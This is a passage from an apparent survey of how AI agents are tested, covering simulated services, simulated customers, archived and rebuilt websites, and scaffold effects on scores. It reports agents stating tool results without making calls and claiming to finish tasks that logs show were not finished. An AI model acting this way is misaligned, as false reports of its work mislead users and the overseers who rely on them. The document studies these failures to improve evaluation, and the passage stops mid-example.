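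Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in a follow-up, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*. They ran agents on 158 requests in three environments: the real services, services simulated by GPT-4o, and services simulated by MirrorAPI, a small model they had trained on about 95,000 calls to more than 7,000 services. Agents scored about as well with MirrorAPI as with the real services but clearly lower with GPT-4o, so a general-purpose model can make an agent look worse than it is even when the model's replies are convincing.

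MirrorAPI was more accurate for services in its training data. On BLEU, which measures overlap in wording from 0 to 100, its replies to successful calls scored between 74 and 86 for those services but only 36 for new ones. A low score does not always mean an error, since two weather reports can differ in wording and both be usable. But an outside tester will often work with a private service that no public model was trained on. The comparison also left out requests whose real services were not working, so it provides little evidence of how an agent copes with an outage.

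### Code written from real calls

A language model can also write the code for a simulated service once, instead of inventing each reply during the test. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this for 12 MCP servers connected to personal accounts, including Slack, Instagram and the office platform Lark. They first called the real servers from test accounts, using both valid requests and invalid ones with missing fields, impossible values or contradictory settings. A model then wrote Python code that reproduced the replies and stored users, messages and calendar events.

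The code correctly reproduced the outcomes of 47 of 50 real interactions with Lark (94%), half of which had succeeded and half failed. A stand-in built only from the documentation got 29 right (58%) and wrongly rejected 13 of the 25 valid requests. Documentation often leaves out some of a service's rules, and this stand-in also enforced rules that did not exist.

With 50 interactions, the true rate could plausibly be between about 84% and 98%. The researchers also restored the correct starting state before each comparison. This tested the code's logic fairly, but it kept an error in one call from affecting the next. In a full run, a stand-in that fails to save a calendar event will also give wrong answers to later questions about that day.

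This method reduces the cost of building a stateful service, which weakens the part of premise 3 about what outsiders can afford. The difficulty shifts to getting access to the real service. The researchers could open test accounts on Slack and Lark, but the public cannot open one on the shop's order system. Some behavior is hard to discover even with an account. For example, a tester who sends one call and records the immediate reply will not see Birch move the money overnight.

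### A database and a customer

τ-bench tests customer-service agents with a database and a simulated customer. Its retail version has 500 customers, 1,000 orders, 115 tasks and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. The tools are ordinary Python functions, so the same call on the same database always gives the same result. A language model plays the customer from a hidden instruction, such as wanting to return a water bottle while being "in debt and sad today". The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the shop's policy and make the right changes.

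At the end, the verifier compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent told the customer any required facts. Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction so that only one final database could be correct. If an instruction did not specify a payment method, for instance, the customer might choose differently each time and a good agent would fail by chance. They found such gaps by running every retail task more than 40 times and reviewing those with low success rates.

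Because its database is fixed, τ-bench can also measure reliability. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, τ-bench estimates its chance of succeeding *k* times in a row as C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Six successes in eight runs give 20/56, or about 36%, for three in a row. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but its average chance of solving a task eight times in a row was about 25%.

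Checking the state also catches agents that describe work they have not done. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) re-scored 33,583 runs with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, agents reported tool results without making any call in 0% to 42.5% of runs. Much of this happened because the harness accepted a tool request and a final answer in the same response, so the agent could answer before the tool had run.

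In another experiment, Gurram put one wrong but correctly formatted argument into an agent's first tool call. The measured error rate rose by 22 percentage points when code checked the calls and the resulting state, but by only 2.5 points when a group of language-model judges scored the same runs.

Later versions of τ-bench make the task harder. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) adds a bank with 698 policy documents, and the agent can discover some tools only by reading these documents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) used this bank with 97 tasks, and code could score all but one of them without a model as judge. *τ-Voice* (2026) moves the conversation to speech, and *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds emotional customers in ten domains.

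The simulated customer is usually the less reliable part of the simulation. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that the customer made an error in 40% of retail conversations and a critical error in 12%. They then built a telecom test in which the customer also has tools, connected to a simulated phone. When the agent asks about airplane mode, the customer checks the phone's state instead of making something up. Errors fell to 16% of conversations, and critical errors to 6%. The refund test could similarly give the customer a simulated bank account, so that the customer reports a missing refund only when the money is missing.

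The problem persists with newer models. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, compared several models for the role of customer and chose GLM-5.2, which had the lowest error rates. With one of the agents, GLM-5.2 still made an error in 62.8% of conversations, and an error affected the result in 23.9%. A language model counted these errors, and τ²-bench used a different judge, so the figures are not directly comparable. But if a fifth or more of the results depend on a simulated customer's mistake, a difference of a few points between two agents is hard to interpret.

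### Simulated customers compared with people

A simulated customer can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer on 165 τ-bench tasks. The same GPT-5.2 agent served these people and 31 simulated customers. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, and scored higher, up to 77.8%, when most of the general-purpose models played the customer.

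The conversations suggest why. These are the shares of customer messages with each feature when GPT-4o played the customer and when people did.

| Feature of the message | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switches to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

A simulated customer may give a name, email address, order number and date in the first message. A real customer is more likely to write only that a teapot arrived broken. The agent then has to ask for the order number and could misread it, for example by confusing 4471 with 4417.

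This is hard to correct with better instructions. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people they had observed, some features of its behavior moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models trained by other researchers to imitate people gave the agent lower scores than real people did, apparently because the models could not follow the task. A simulated customer that gives the agent a low score is therefore not necessarily realistic.

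Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers can either understate or overstate an agent's success with real people. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and recruited about 40 people for most of their groups in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five runs with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

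Selection partly explains the first result. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks that looked impossible were only hard. The second result is harder to explain by selection. The agent solved about 68% of all retail tasks with the same simulated customer, so new runs on the tasks at the 60% level should have scored about the same or slightly higher. But each level had only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of the gap.

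The choice of simulated customer also affects the score. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model simulating the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Among human participants, it succeeded with 50.6% of Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English, a difference that a test with one uniformly polite simulated customer cannot reveal.

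If every agent's score rose by the same amount with a simulated customer, the shop could still use one to choose between two versions of its agent. The human study by Zhou and colleagues used only one agent, so it can't show whether scores rise equally. An exception might be an agent that rarely asks questions and does well only because the simulated customer volunteers everything.

### Events that arrive while the agent works

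In τ-bench, nothing happens until the agent or the customer acts. Meta's *ARE* (2025) is a platform for building environments that keep changing, using simulated or real applications. Its accompanying benchmark, GAIA2, simulates a phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. Each app keeps its own data, and a schedule triggers events at set times or after other events. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who should order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

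The clock keeps running while the model generates its response, so a slow agent can miss the three-minute deadline even if every decision it makes is correct. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) pauses the clock when a model provider has an outage and then adds back a realistic delay, so that the outage doesn't count against the agent. Among the models in the paper's main comparison, GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 42%, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks, a weakness that would have been hidden if the simulation had paused for each response.

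The same design could reproduce Birch's overnight payment. The tester would schedule the money to leave at 2 a.m. and have the customer complain at 9 p.m. that nothing has arrived. The test would show whether the agent explains the delay or hastily issues a second refund. Events also add a part that can break, as in the Harbor adapter that never delivered them.

GAIA2's verifier checks only actions that change something, so the agent can read freely. It compares the names, arguments, order and timing of these actions with a reference solution, and uses a language model only for flexible text such as emails. On 450 runs labelled by people, it agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a verifier that used only a language model. Only 53% of the runs that the model-only verifier passed were successful. These results show that the scoring is accurate, but not that the simulated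 apps behave like real ones. Testing that would require running the same tasks on a real phone.

### Swapping in a stand-in through MCP

If the agent gets its tools from an MCP server, a tester can replace the service by changing the server's address. *Black-Box Agent Testing with MCP* (2025) shows this with an email test. The tester's server offers a task list and a fake inbox containing one message. The agent starts with that server's address, which is all it shares with the test. Its task is to answer unread mail with an out-of-office reply. The test then checks that the agent sent exactly one email, an out-of-office reply, to the right address.

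The tester would give the refund agent the same three tools, with the same names, descriptions and schemas, but connected to a test database. The prompt, scaffold and model stay as they are, so the test, unlike the joint government exercise, covers the agent that customers use.

The tester should usually replace related tools together. If a gateway sent only `issue_refund` to a fake server, a later lookup in the real shop would show no refund. This is the same contradiction that the canned replies produced, and it would occur even if both servers worked correctly.

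The swap fails when the tester cannot change the tool's address, as with built-in search that runs on the model provider's servers. The tester could switch off the built-in search and offer a substitute, but an agent with a different search tool may find different courier notices and make different decisions. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) deals with a similar problem in tests of scientific research. It provides search tools over MCP that return only papers published before a fixed date, and its leaderboard takes account of which tools each agent used. Readers can therefore see when agents used different tools, but a tester still cannot control an agent's own search.

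An outside tester also needs someone to change the address. If the agent runs on the shop's servers, only the shop can do that, and a shop willing to help could just as well connect its private payment code to a fake payment provider. MCP therefore saves work for a tester who already has the developer's cooperation, but it does not replace that cooperation.

*LiveMCPBench* (2025) uses real tools instead of simulated ones, on the grounds that MCP gives them a stable interface. This helps with changes in how tools are called, but a search service's results can still change every day, so the tester has to choose between current results and repeatable ones.

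### When a result carries over to real use

A failure in simulation is informative if the real service and a real customer could have given the responses that led to it, and if the verifier correctly marked it as a failure. The tester can check both conditions for a single run. For a pass to be informative, the simulation must also include the situations in which the agent would go wrong, such as Birch's time-outs.

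The documentation-only version of Lark can cause a false failure. It rejected 13 valid requests that the real Lark accepted. If an agent sends one of these requests, receives an error and gives up, the verifier will correctly report that the task is unfinished, even though the real Lark accepted the same request. The tester can discover this by sending the request to Lark from a test account.

Yao and colleagues describe a false pass in their own benchmark. The retail policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before a return. An agent that skips this step can still pass, because the customer wanted the return and the final database is correct. The tools worked correctly, so a more faithful copy of the database would not have helped. The test needs a customer who asks what a return would involve and then decides to keep the item. An agent that processes the return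 too early would then leave the database in the wrong state, and the existing verifier would catch the error.

Customers' opinions roughly indicate how often scores and experience disagree. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people considered 33% of the passes unsuccessful or only partly successful, and 70.6% of the failures successful. These percentages are not the rates of false passes and false failures, because the people could not see the database, some tasks had errors, and a customer may be pleased with a wrong result, such as receiving $4,471 for a teapot. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the main conclusions and the ranking of agents hold.

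## Testing on live, archived and rebuilt websites

An outsider can rarely compare a simulated order system with the real one, because the shop keeps the real one private. Public websites are easier to compare with their copies, because anyone can send a web agent to the real site, save its pages or build a working replica. The agent can use the same browser in all three cases, with the same clicks and view of the page. Any loss of realism then comes from holding the site's content and behavior fixed, not from the interface.

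Suppose a customer asks a browser agent to order a teapot for under $40 from a shop's public site. A tester could run this task on the live site, an archived copy or a rebuilt version.

| | Live site | Stored pages | Rebuilt site |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Anything the site allows, though orders cost real money | Whatever someone recorded, plus anything that runs inside the page | Whatever the builders programmed |
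| What repeats exactly | Nothing reliably | Each saved response | Content, starting state and rules |
| How the tester checks success | A person or a model reads the answer and screenshots | Code checks the final page, or compares each action with a recorded one | Code checks the database or an event log |

### What changes on a live site

WebVoyager, a benchmark from 2024, has 643 tasks on 15 live sites, including Amazon and Google Flights. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited every task by hand for *Emergence WebVoyager*. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, such as January 2024 for a hotel stay that can no longer be booked. Testers usually move these dates forward, but a date eight months away can take more clicks in a calendar than one next week, so two teams may run the same task at different levels of difficulty. Tasks can also differ by location, because ESPN's home page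 can show different sports in different countries and some sites show European visitors a cookie notice.

Some changes to a website make a task impossible whatever the date. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites two measurements for Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 real sites. WebCanvas found that 12% of the tasks it sampled had expired within a year, and a later study found that nearly half of the original tasks were out of date within two years. At a steady 12% a year, only about 23% would have expired after two years, so either the studies sampled or counted tasks differently, or tasks began to expire faster.

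Many sites also block automated browsers. In experiments for *WebHarbor* (2026), a project that rebuilds websites for agents, bot detection blocked about 38% of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses live websites. When the team compared three agents on it, only 139 tasks gave a valid result for all three. Of those, 128 only involved finding information, partly because the benchmark has few tasks of other kinds. The comparison therefore provides very little evidence about buying or booking, where mistakes are more serious.

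Blocked runs are hard to score. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which rates online shops on how well agents can use them, points out that a failure on a live site mixes the agent's limits with the site's restrictions and missing information. If a shop blocks the agent, counting the run as a failure describes the customer's experience fairly but understates the agent's ability. Leaving the run out measures ability more fairly but overstates how well the agent serves customers, so a careful tester would report results with and without blocked runs.

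Akkil and colleagues rewrote WebVoyager with dates set relative to the day of the test, a required website for each task and clearer criteria for human graders. OpenAI's Operator agent succeeded on 68.6% of the revised benchmark, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original. The revision also removed tasks that a model could answer from memory, such as the 100-meter world record, but these made up only about 15% of the original. Even if Operator had solved all of them, removing them would lower its score only from 87% to about 85%, so most of the gap must come from other changes to the tasks, the scoring or the sites.

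Scoring is a separate problem, because an outsider cannot look in Amazon's database to see what the agent did. Akkil and colleagues cite 20–40% disagreement between automatic judges and people on WebVoyager. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) scored the same runs under different rules. The ranking stayed the same, but most of one agent's lead over another could disappear when the judge had to find evidence in the record that the agent had finished, instead of predicting whether it probably had.

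They also found that more accurate scores can give a less accurate comparison between agents. Suppose two agents actually succeed on 60% and 50% of tasks, and a lenient judge gives them 70% and 60%. Both scores are ten points too high, but the difference between them is still correct. A stricter judge that gives 61% and 56% is closer to each agent's true success rate but halves the difference.

### Why stored pages break

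The simplest way to stop a site from changing is to save a copy. *Mind2Web* (2023) captured snapshots of real sites and full traces of the interactions in each task, so that researchers could replay the tasks offline. In the usual test, the agent predicts the next action at each step, and its prediction is compared with the recorded action. If the person recorded shopping for a teapot found it through the menu, an agent that uses the search box gets the first step wrong, even though searching would also lead to the teapot.

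A web archive gives the agent more freedom. The tester browses the shop while software saves each request from the browser and each response, including scripts and images. During the test, a replay server answers each request with the response saved for that address. The first page looks and behaves much like the original, but the agent can soon do something that the tester did not:

1. The agent clicks on "Kettles". The tester never opened that page, so the replay server has no response for its address and shows an error.
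2. The agent searches for "blue teapot". On the live site, the shop's server would search the catalog and send back a list. The archive contains the list for "teapot", which the tester typed, but neither the catalog nor the program that searched it. A filter still works if it runs as a script inside the page and the page already holds all the products.
3. The agent logs in. The shop's server would normally check the password and issue a session ID, a code that identifies the visitor in later requests. The replay server can only return a saved welcome page, perhaps even after a wrong password. If the agent then orders a teapot, the order history still shows the orders from the day of the recording.
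4. The agent opens the delivery calendar. A script puts the current time into the address it requests, so the address no longer matches the saved one. The calendar stays empty even though the archive contains its data.

Random numbers cause the same trouble as the clock. *Paper Summary* (2025), a post about the web-archiving system Jawa, describes a Google advertising script that put a random value into a web address, so the archived ad failed to load. Goel, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trace poor copies to scripts that run differently each time the page loads and request files missing from the archive.

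One remedy is to make the scripts produce the same values on every run. Chromium, the open-source browser project, has replay code that replaces the random-number function with one that returns 0.462 for the first 25 calls and 0.562 for the next 25. Another remedy is to ignore the parts of an address that look random when matching it to the recording. As with recorded tool calls, loose matching is safe for an advertisement but not for a product number, because a near match is a different product.

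An archived page can behave differently from the original even when the archive has saved every file. The archive has to edit the page's code so that the browser fetches files from the archive rather than from the original site. Zhu, Sun and Madhyastha show in *Detecting and Diagnosing Errors in Serving Archived Web Pages* that editing scripts in this way can change how the page behaves.

*WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) works within these limits by testing only short steps, such as choosing a date or moving a slider. Its 438 tasks use archived copies of 29 real sites and 62 synthetic ones, and a small program checks each result, such as whether the slider is set to 4. Of the 238 development tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 84.3% of those on synthetic pages and 81.7% of those on real pages, while GPT-5 completed 72.7% and 61.7%.

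The real pages may not be the cause of that gap, because the two groups contain different tasks. On the separate test set, which uses only real pages, Claude scored 64.8%. This differs by 17 points from its score on the other real pages, far more than its gap between synthetic and real pages. The choice of task may matter more here than the origin of the page.

### Rebuilding the site

Testing whether an agent can search, log in and place an order requires a working site. *WebArena* (2023) provides standalone sites that run the same open-source software as many real shops and forums and contain data from real sites. They have no CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out bots), and their content changes only when the agent changes it. The tester can check the result on the site itself.

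A test on a fixed site also keeps any errors in its tasks and answers. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 20% of WebArena's tasks have ambiguous instructions or wrong answers. In one task, the agent must buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The official answer is that this is impossible because the site cannot sort by rating, so an agent that bought a product with a 100% rating was marked wrong. Such errors mattered little when agents solved few tasks, but they now limit how high a good agent can score.

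Miyai and colleagues spent more than 300 hours writing 532 new tasks for four of WebArena's sites. GPT-4o scored 42.8% on WebArena and at most 6.8% on the new tasks. Both results come from the same simulated sites, so a test on an accurate copy of a shop's website can be easy or hard, and its tasks may not resemble what customers want to do.

Rebuilt sites can also give away the answer. If the replica's catalog has only one teapot under $40, the agent does not have to compare anything. The WebHarbor team addresses this by instructing its coding agents to include at least five near misses for each task, such as a teapot that meets every requirement except price. The instructions also ban search results that always put the correct item first.

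### Adding pop-ups and redesigns

Yuan and colleagues criticize WebArena and similar benchmarks as too clean because they lack the pop-ups, cookie notices and delays of real sites. WebForge, from April 2026, uses four AI agents to build websites with these disturbances. The first agent plans a task, the second builds the site with text and images from real sites, the third repairs faults and adds the disturbances, and the fourth replays the solution in a real browser. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed the replay check. Gemini 3 Pro solved 75.9% of those, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 69.9%.

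Each WebForge site is a set of files with no server behind it, so it is easy to copy and to test repeatedly. But the browser receives everything, possibly including the answer, so the builders encrypt the data and add misleading codes. The site also keeps its state in one browser, so if an agent cancels a teapot order, a shop employee on another computer won't see the cancellation. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that such sites cannot reproduce changing prices, several people editing at once or real database transactions. WebForge removes much of the cost of building a site and makes it somewhat less artificially tidy, but it leaves out the server, where many consequential errors occur.

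Their experiments measure what each stage of the pipeline contributes to the share of solvable tasks, so they also don't show how much the disturbances lower an agent's score. *StressWeb* (2026) addresses this more directly by adding controlled disturbances to simulated sites to find out how reliably agents cope.

A fixed site also leaves out the redesigns that agents would meet in real use. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions based on different eras of the web. Testing 231 goals on every version gives 1,386 tasks. Because the goals and data stay the same, any difference in score between versions must come from the design or chance. The results are averages over three runs.

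Qwen-3 VL 8B scored between 20.4% and 27.8%, depending on the version, when it read the page code. With screenshots that had labels on the clickable elements, it scored between 2.6% and 21.4%, so a tester who used only one version could report almost any figure in that range. Gemma-3 12B varied less, scoring between 8.1% and 10.7% with plain screenshots. People scored about 97% overall.

Training on a fixed site can make the problem worse. Before training, the small text model Qwen-3 4B scored 18.8% on the fifth version, a modern design with pop-up advertisements in its shop. Ishmam and Marino then trained it on only the oldest version, using their own method, which teaches a model to imitate another agent's reasoning, plans and notes as well as its actions. Its score rose slightly on the oldest version but fell to 9.7% on the fifth. This is a concern for premise 4, because developers who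 tune an agent to a standard test site may reduce its success on other sites.

The models in TimeWarp had between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and frontier models may handle design changes much better. The method lets testers control and repeat changes in website design, which they can't do on the live web. But it covers only six designs, mostly past ones chosen by its builders, and a real shop's next redesign may not resemble any of them.

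### Reading success from an event log

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how to check whether an agent succeeded. Its six Russian-language mock sites log each meaningful action the agent takes, such as choosing a fare or paying. A task to buy a train ticket requires seven log entries with the right details, so an agent that picks the wrong fare but gets the other six right scores zero. The log also records steps that the final state can hide. If an agent ordered two teapots and then cancelled one, the remaining order would look correct, but the log would show the cancellation.

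In the OpenManus scaffold, GPT-5.6 Luna reported finishing all 152 tasks, but according to the log it had finished only 59%. In another scaffold, OpenHands, it reported finishing 64%, and the logged figure was 63%. All four models tested in OpenManus reported finishing at least 97% of tasks, so these reports are little evidence of success. Each combination of model and scaffold was run only once. With 152 tasks, a score near 60% has a standard error of about four points, which is far too small to explain the 41-point gap in OpenManus.

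WebPageBench can also change one control at a time. For example, it can replace a pop-up calendar with a text box for the date while keeping the instruction and the required log entries the same. Of the 152 tasks, 87 are variants like this or copies in a dark color scheme. The published results combine these 87 tasks with the original ones, so they do not yet show how much a different calendar affects an agent.

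Scoring an agent from a log built into the site is much more dependable than asking a judge to read screenshots, but it requires control of the site's code, so outsiders could not do it on Amazon. The mock sites also lack bot defenses, real payments and changing content, so they test agents under simpler conditions than live sites do.

### The same agents on real and rebuilt sites

WebHarbor, from November 2026, comes closest to testing whether results carry over between rebuilt and live sites. Its 57 contributors spent about five months rebuilding 153 real sites, with 3,518 tasks, including logins, bookings and purchases. Sites as large as Amazon couldn't be copied in full, so coding agents built only the pages and data that the tasks needed, then ran each task and added whatever was missing. People compared the replicas with the originals and, in a pilot with 26 sites, found visual defects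 in 13 and broken or shallow interactions in 14.

Each site went through two or three reviews, each lasting one to two hours. Reviewing all 153 sites therefore took roughly 300 to 900 hours, not counting the contributors' own work. Coding agents have made replicas much cheaper to build, but a small outside team would still struggle to check this many.

The WebHarbor team compares four models on WebVoyager's live sites and on its replicas of the same sites.

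| Model | Live sites | Replicas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | +10.2 |

The ranking is the same in both columns. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so this would happen by chance about one time in 24. The gaps between models agree less well. Qwen3-VL-235B leads GPT-5.1 by 10.5 points on the live sites but by only 1.7 points on the replicas, a lead so small that another set of runs might reverse it. A tester also couldn't predict live scores by subtracting a fixed amount from the replica scores, since the difference ranges from 4.4 to 18.8 points.

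*WebHarbor* attributes the higher replica scores to the absence of blocking and outdated content, which is plausible because 22% of the WebVoyager tasks were out of date. But the replicas may also be easier, with fewer products to search through and fewer distractions. The live score for Qwen3-VL-4B matches one that *WebHarbor* takes from an earlier paper for another comparison, where the scores exclude runs stopped by CAPTCHAs. If the live scores here also exclude those runs, blocking explains less of the difference. The live and replica runs may also have taken place months apart. A better experiment would run each agent on both versions on the same day, with the same scoring, and compare the results task by task.

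WebForge offers weaker evidence of agreement. Yuan and colleagues note that Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an OpenAI model rank in the same order on WebForge and on an independent benchmark. Three models would match in order by chance one time in six, and the two tests used different OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.

Even on a replica, an agent's success rate can depend on the scoring method. On *WebHarbor*'s 306 test tasks, an AI judge scored GPT-6 Astra at about 95%, while scripted verifiers scored it at 83% to 87%, depending on the scaffold. The team had already selected tasks on which the two methods mostly agreed, so the methods may disagree more on ordinary tasks.

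Training results also suggest that the replicas resemble real sites. Starting from the same model, the team trained one agent entirely on replicas and compared it with an agent that other researchers had trained on live sites. The replica-trained agent scored 81.2% on live WebVoyager and 70.4% on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 74.1% and 67.0% for the live-trained agent. None of WebVoyager's 15 sites was among the replicas used for training. The live-trained agent's scores come from the other researchers' paper, so changes to the live sites could explain some of the difference. But the replica-trained agent would very probably not have scored this well if it had learned habits from the replicas that fail on real pages.

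## How scaffolds, protocols and hardware change scores

GPT-6 Astra's score on the rebuilt websites varied by about four points depending on the scaffold, although the sites and tasks stayed the same. Standardizing a test requires choosing a scaffold, a format for the model's actions, and a machine to run everything on, and each choice can change the score.

Scores also vary when nothing in the setup changes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, using three models and two scaffolds. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they picked. A difference of two or three points between scaffolds or machines therefore means little until the tester has reproduced it in repeated runs.

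### Eight models, four scaffolds

Shi and colleagues ran the largest comparison, testing eight models on 54 of Harbor's adapted benchmarks with three attempts per task. Each model ran in two scaffolds. One was Terminus-2, which works with any company's models and acts only by typing into a terminal. The other was its developer's own product, or native scaffold: Codex for OpenAI's models, Claude Code for Anthropic's and Gemini CLI for Google's.

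The researchers then fitted a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of the benchmark's difficulty, an effect of the model and an effect of the scaffold. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst models were 0.451 apart, 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst scaffolds.

This ratio depends on which models are compared. GPT-5 nano, the weakest, accounts for much of the range. The three companies' leading models differed by at most 0.106, only slightly more than the scaffolds did. A team choosing among leading models could therefore gain about as much from a better scaffold as from a better model.

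The scaffold effects also differed between companies. By the same estimates, OpenAI's models gained 0.087 from Codex compared with Terminus-2, Anthropic's gained 0.042 from Claude Code, and Google's gained 0.005 from Gemini CLI. These are averages over all 54 benchmarks, so a scaffold that raises coding scores but lowers research scores could appear to have no effect. There is some sign of this in the data. Shi and colleagues found that the strongest pattern in the scores was general ability, but the second strongest, which accounted for about 10% of the variation, completely separated the Terminus-2 results from the native ones.

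Some smaller experiments found much larger effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three scaffolds with five models on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions varied by up to 28 points depending on the scaffold. The researchers had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold on those questions.

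The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports contrary figures. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. But the second range covers fewer scaffolds and combines two models.

Newer coding results suggest that the scaffold's effect on scores varies by model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 repaired tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Although Kimi K3's scores were close across scaffolds, it used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in the mini-swe-agent scaffold and 1.3 million in Pi.

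*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on customer service tasks, using the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. GPT-4o scored 66.7% in its best scaffold and 40.0% in its worst. That is a difference of only four of 15 tasks, and an exact rerun of another model changed its score by two tasks, so chance could explain a good part of the gap. But all three models did worst in the same scaffold, which would happen by chance only about one time in 16.

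### The same score from different tasks

An agent's average score can stay the same even when the tasks it solves change. Suppose a strong model and a weak model each handle ten refund complaints, once in scaffold A and once in scaffold B.

| | Solved in A | Solved in B | Solved in both | Solved in either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 1 to 8 | 2 to 9 | 7 | 9 | 78% |
| Weak model | 1 to 3 | 3 to 5 | 1 | 5 | 20% |

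Switching models changes the score by five complaints. Switching scaffolds leaves the score the same but changes which complaints the weak model solves. In scaffold B, it fails two of the three complaints it solved in scaffold A, so a shop that tested it in A and then used it in B would be wrong about which customers it can help.

Terminal-Bench found this pattern on Harbor-Index, the 82 hard tasks that remained after the reviews of Harbor's adapted benchmarks. It ran each model on each task twice, once in Terminus-2 and once in a second scaffold. The second scaffold was the model's native one for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Code for six other models, most of them open-weight.

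| Model | Solved in native scaffold or Claude Code | Solved in Terminus-2 | Solved in both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 17 | 11 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 | 14 | 5 | 23% |
| Six other models, combined | 27 | 24 | 4 | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 6 | 1 | 7% |

None of the differences in score is statistically significant, but the test could detect only large ones. GPT-5.5 solved nine tasks only in Codex and six only in Terminus-2. With 15 such tasks, the split would have to be at least 12 to 3 to reach significance, a difference of about 11 points on the whole set.

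Terminal-Bench concludes that the scaffold affects weaker models more. The overlap figures are weak evidence for this because each model had only one attempt per scaffold, and a second attempt in the same scaffold would also have solved some different tasks. If Gemini's ten successes in one scaffold and six in the other were random draws from about 80 tasks, they would overlap on 0.75 tasks on average, and they overlapped on one. GPT-5.5's successes would overlap on about four, and they overlapped on 11. So GPT-5.5 could reliably solve some of these tasks, while Gemini's successes look close to luck. Rerunning each model in the same scaffold would show how much of the change is due to the scaffold.

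Overlap also rises when the tasks are easier. Based on counts from Dan and colleagues, the tasks GLM-5.3 solved in mini-swe-agent and in Pi overlapped by about 94%. It solved more than 95% of the coding tasks in each scaffold, so the two sets could hardly differ. An earlier version, GLM 5.2, was one of the six models with a combined overlap of 9% on Harbor-Index.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that scaffolds suit particular tasks. It analyzes nearly 30,000 runs from the HAL leaderboard and estimates an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, and most of HAL's benchmarks had results from only two scaffolds.

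### What the model sees and writes

Terminus-2 put models at a systematic disadvantage on Harbor-Index tasks that required an image, because it sends the model only text. Each model ran in Terminus-2 and one other scaffold. Among image tasks that a model solved in only one of the two, 12 were solved in the other scaffold and one in Terminus-2. Among tasks without images, the corresponding counts were 37 and 39. If a tester ran the refund agent's model in Terminus-2, the model could read the complaint but not see the photo of the cracked lid, so a wrong decision would not show how well the model judges photos.

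Terminus-2 also requires the model to write every action as JSON. Suppose the agent wants to type this command:

```bash
refund 4471 --note "cracked lid"
```

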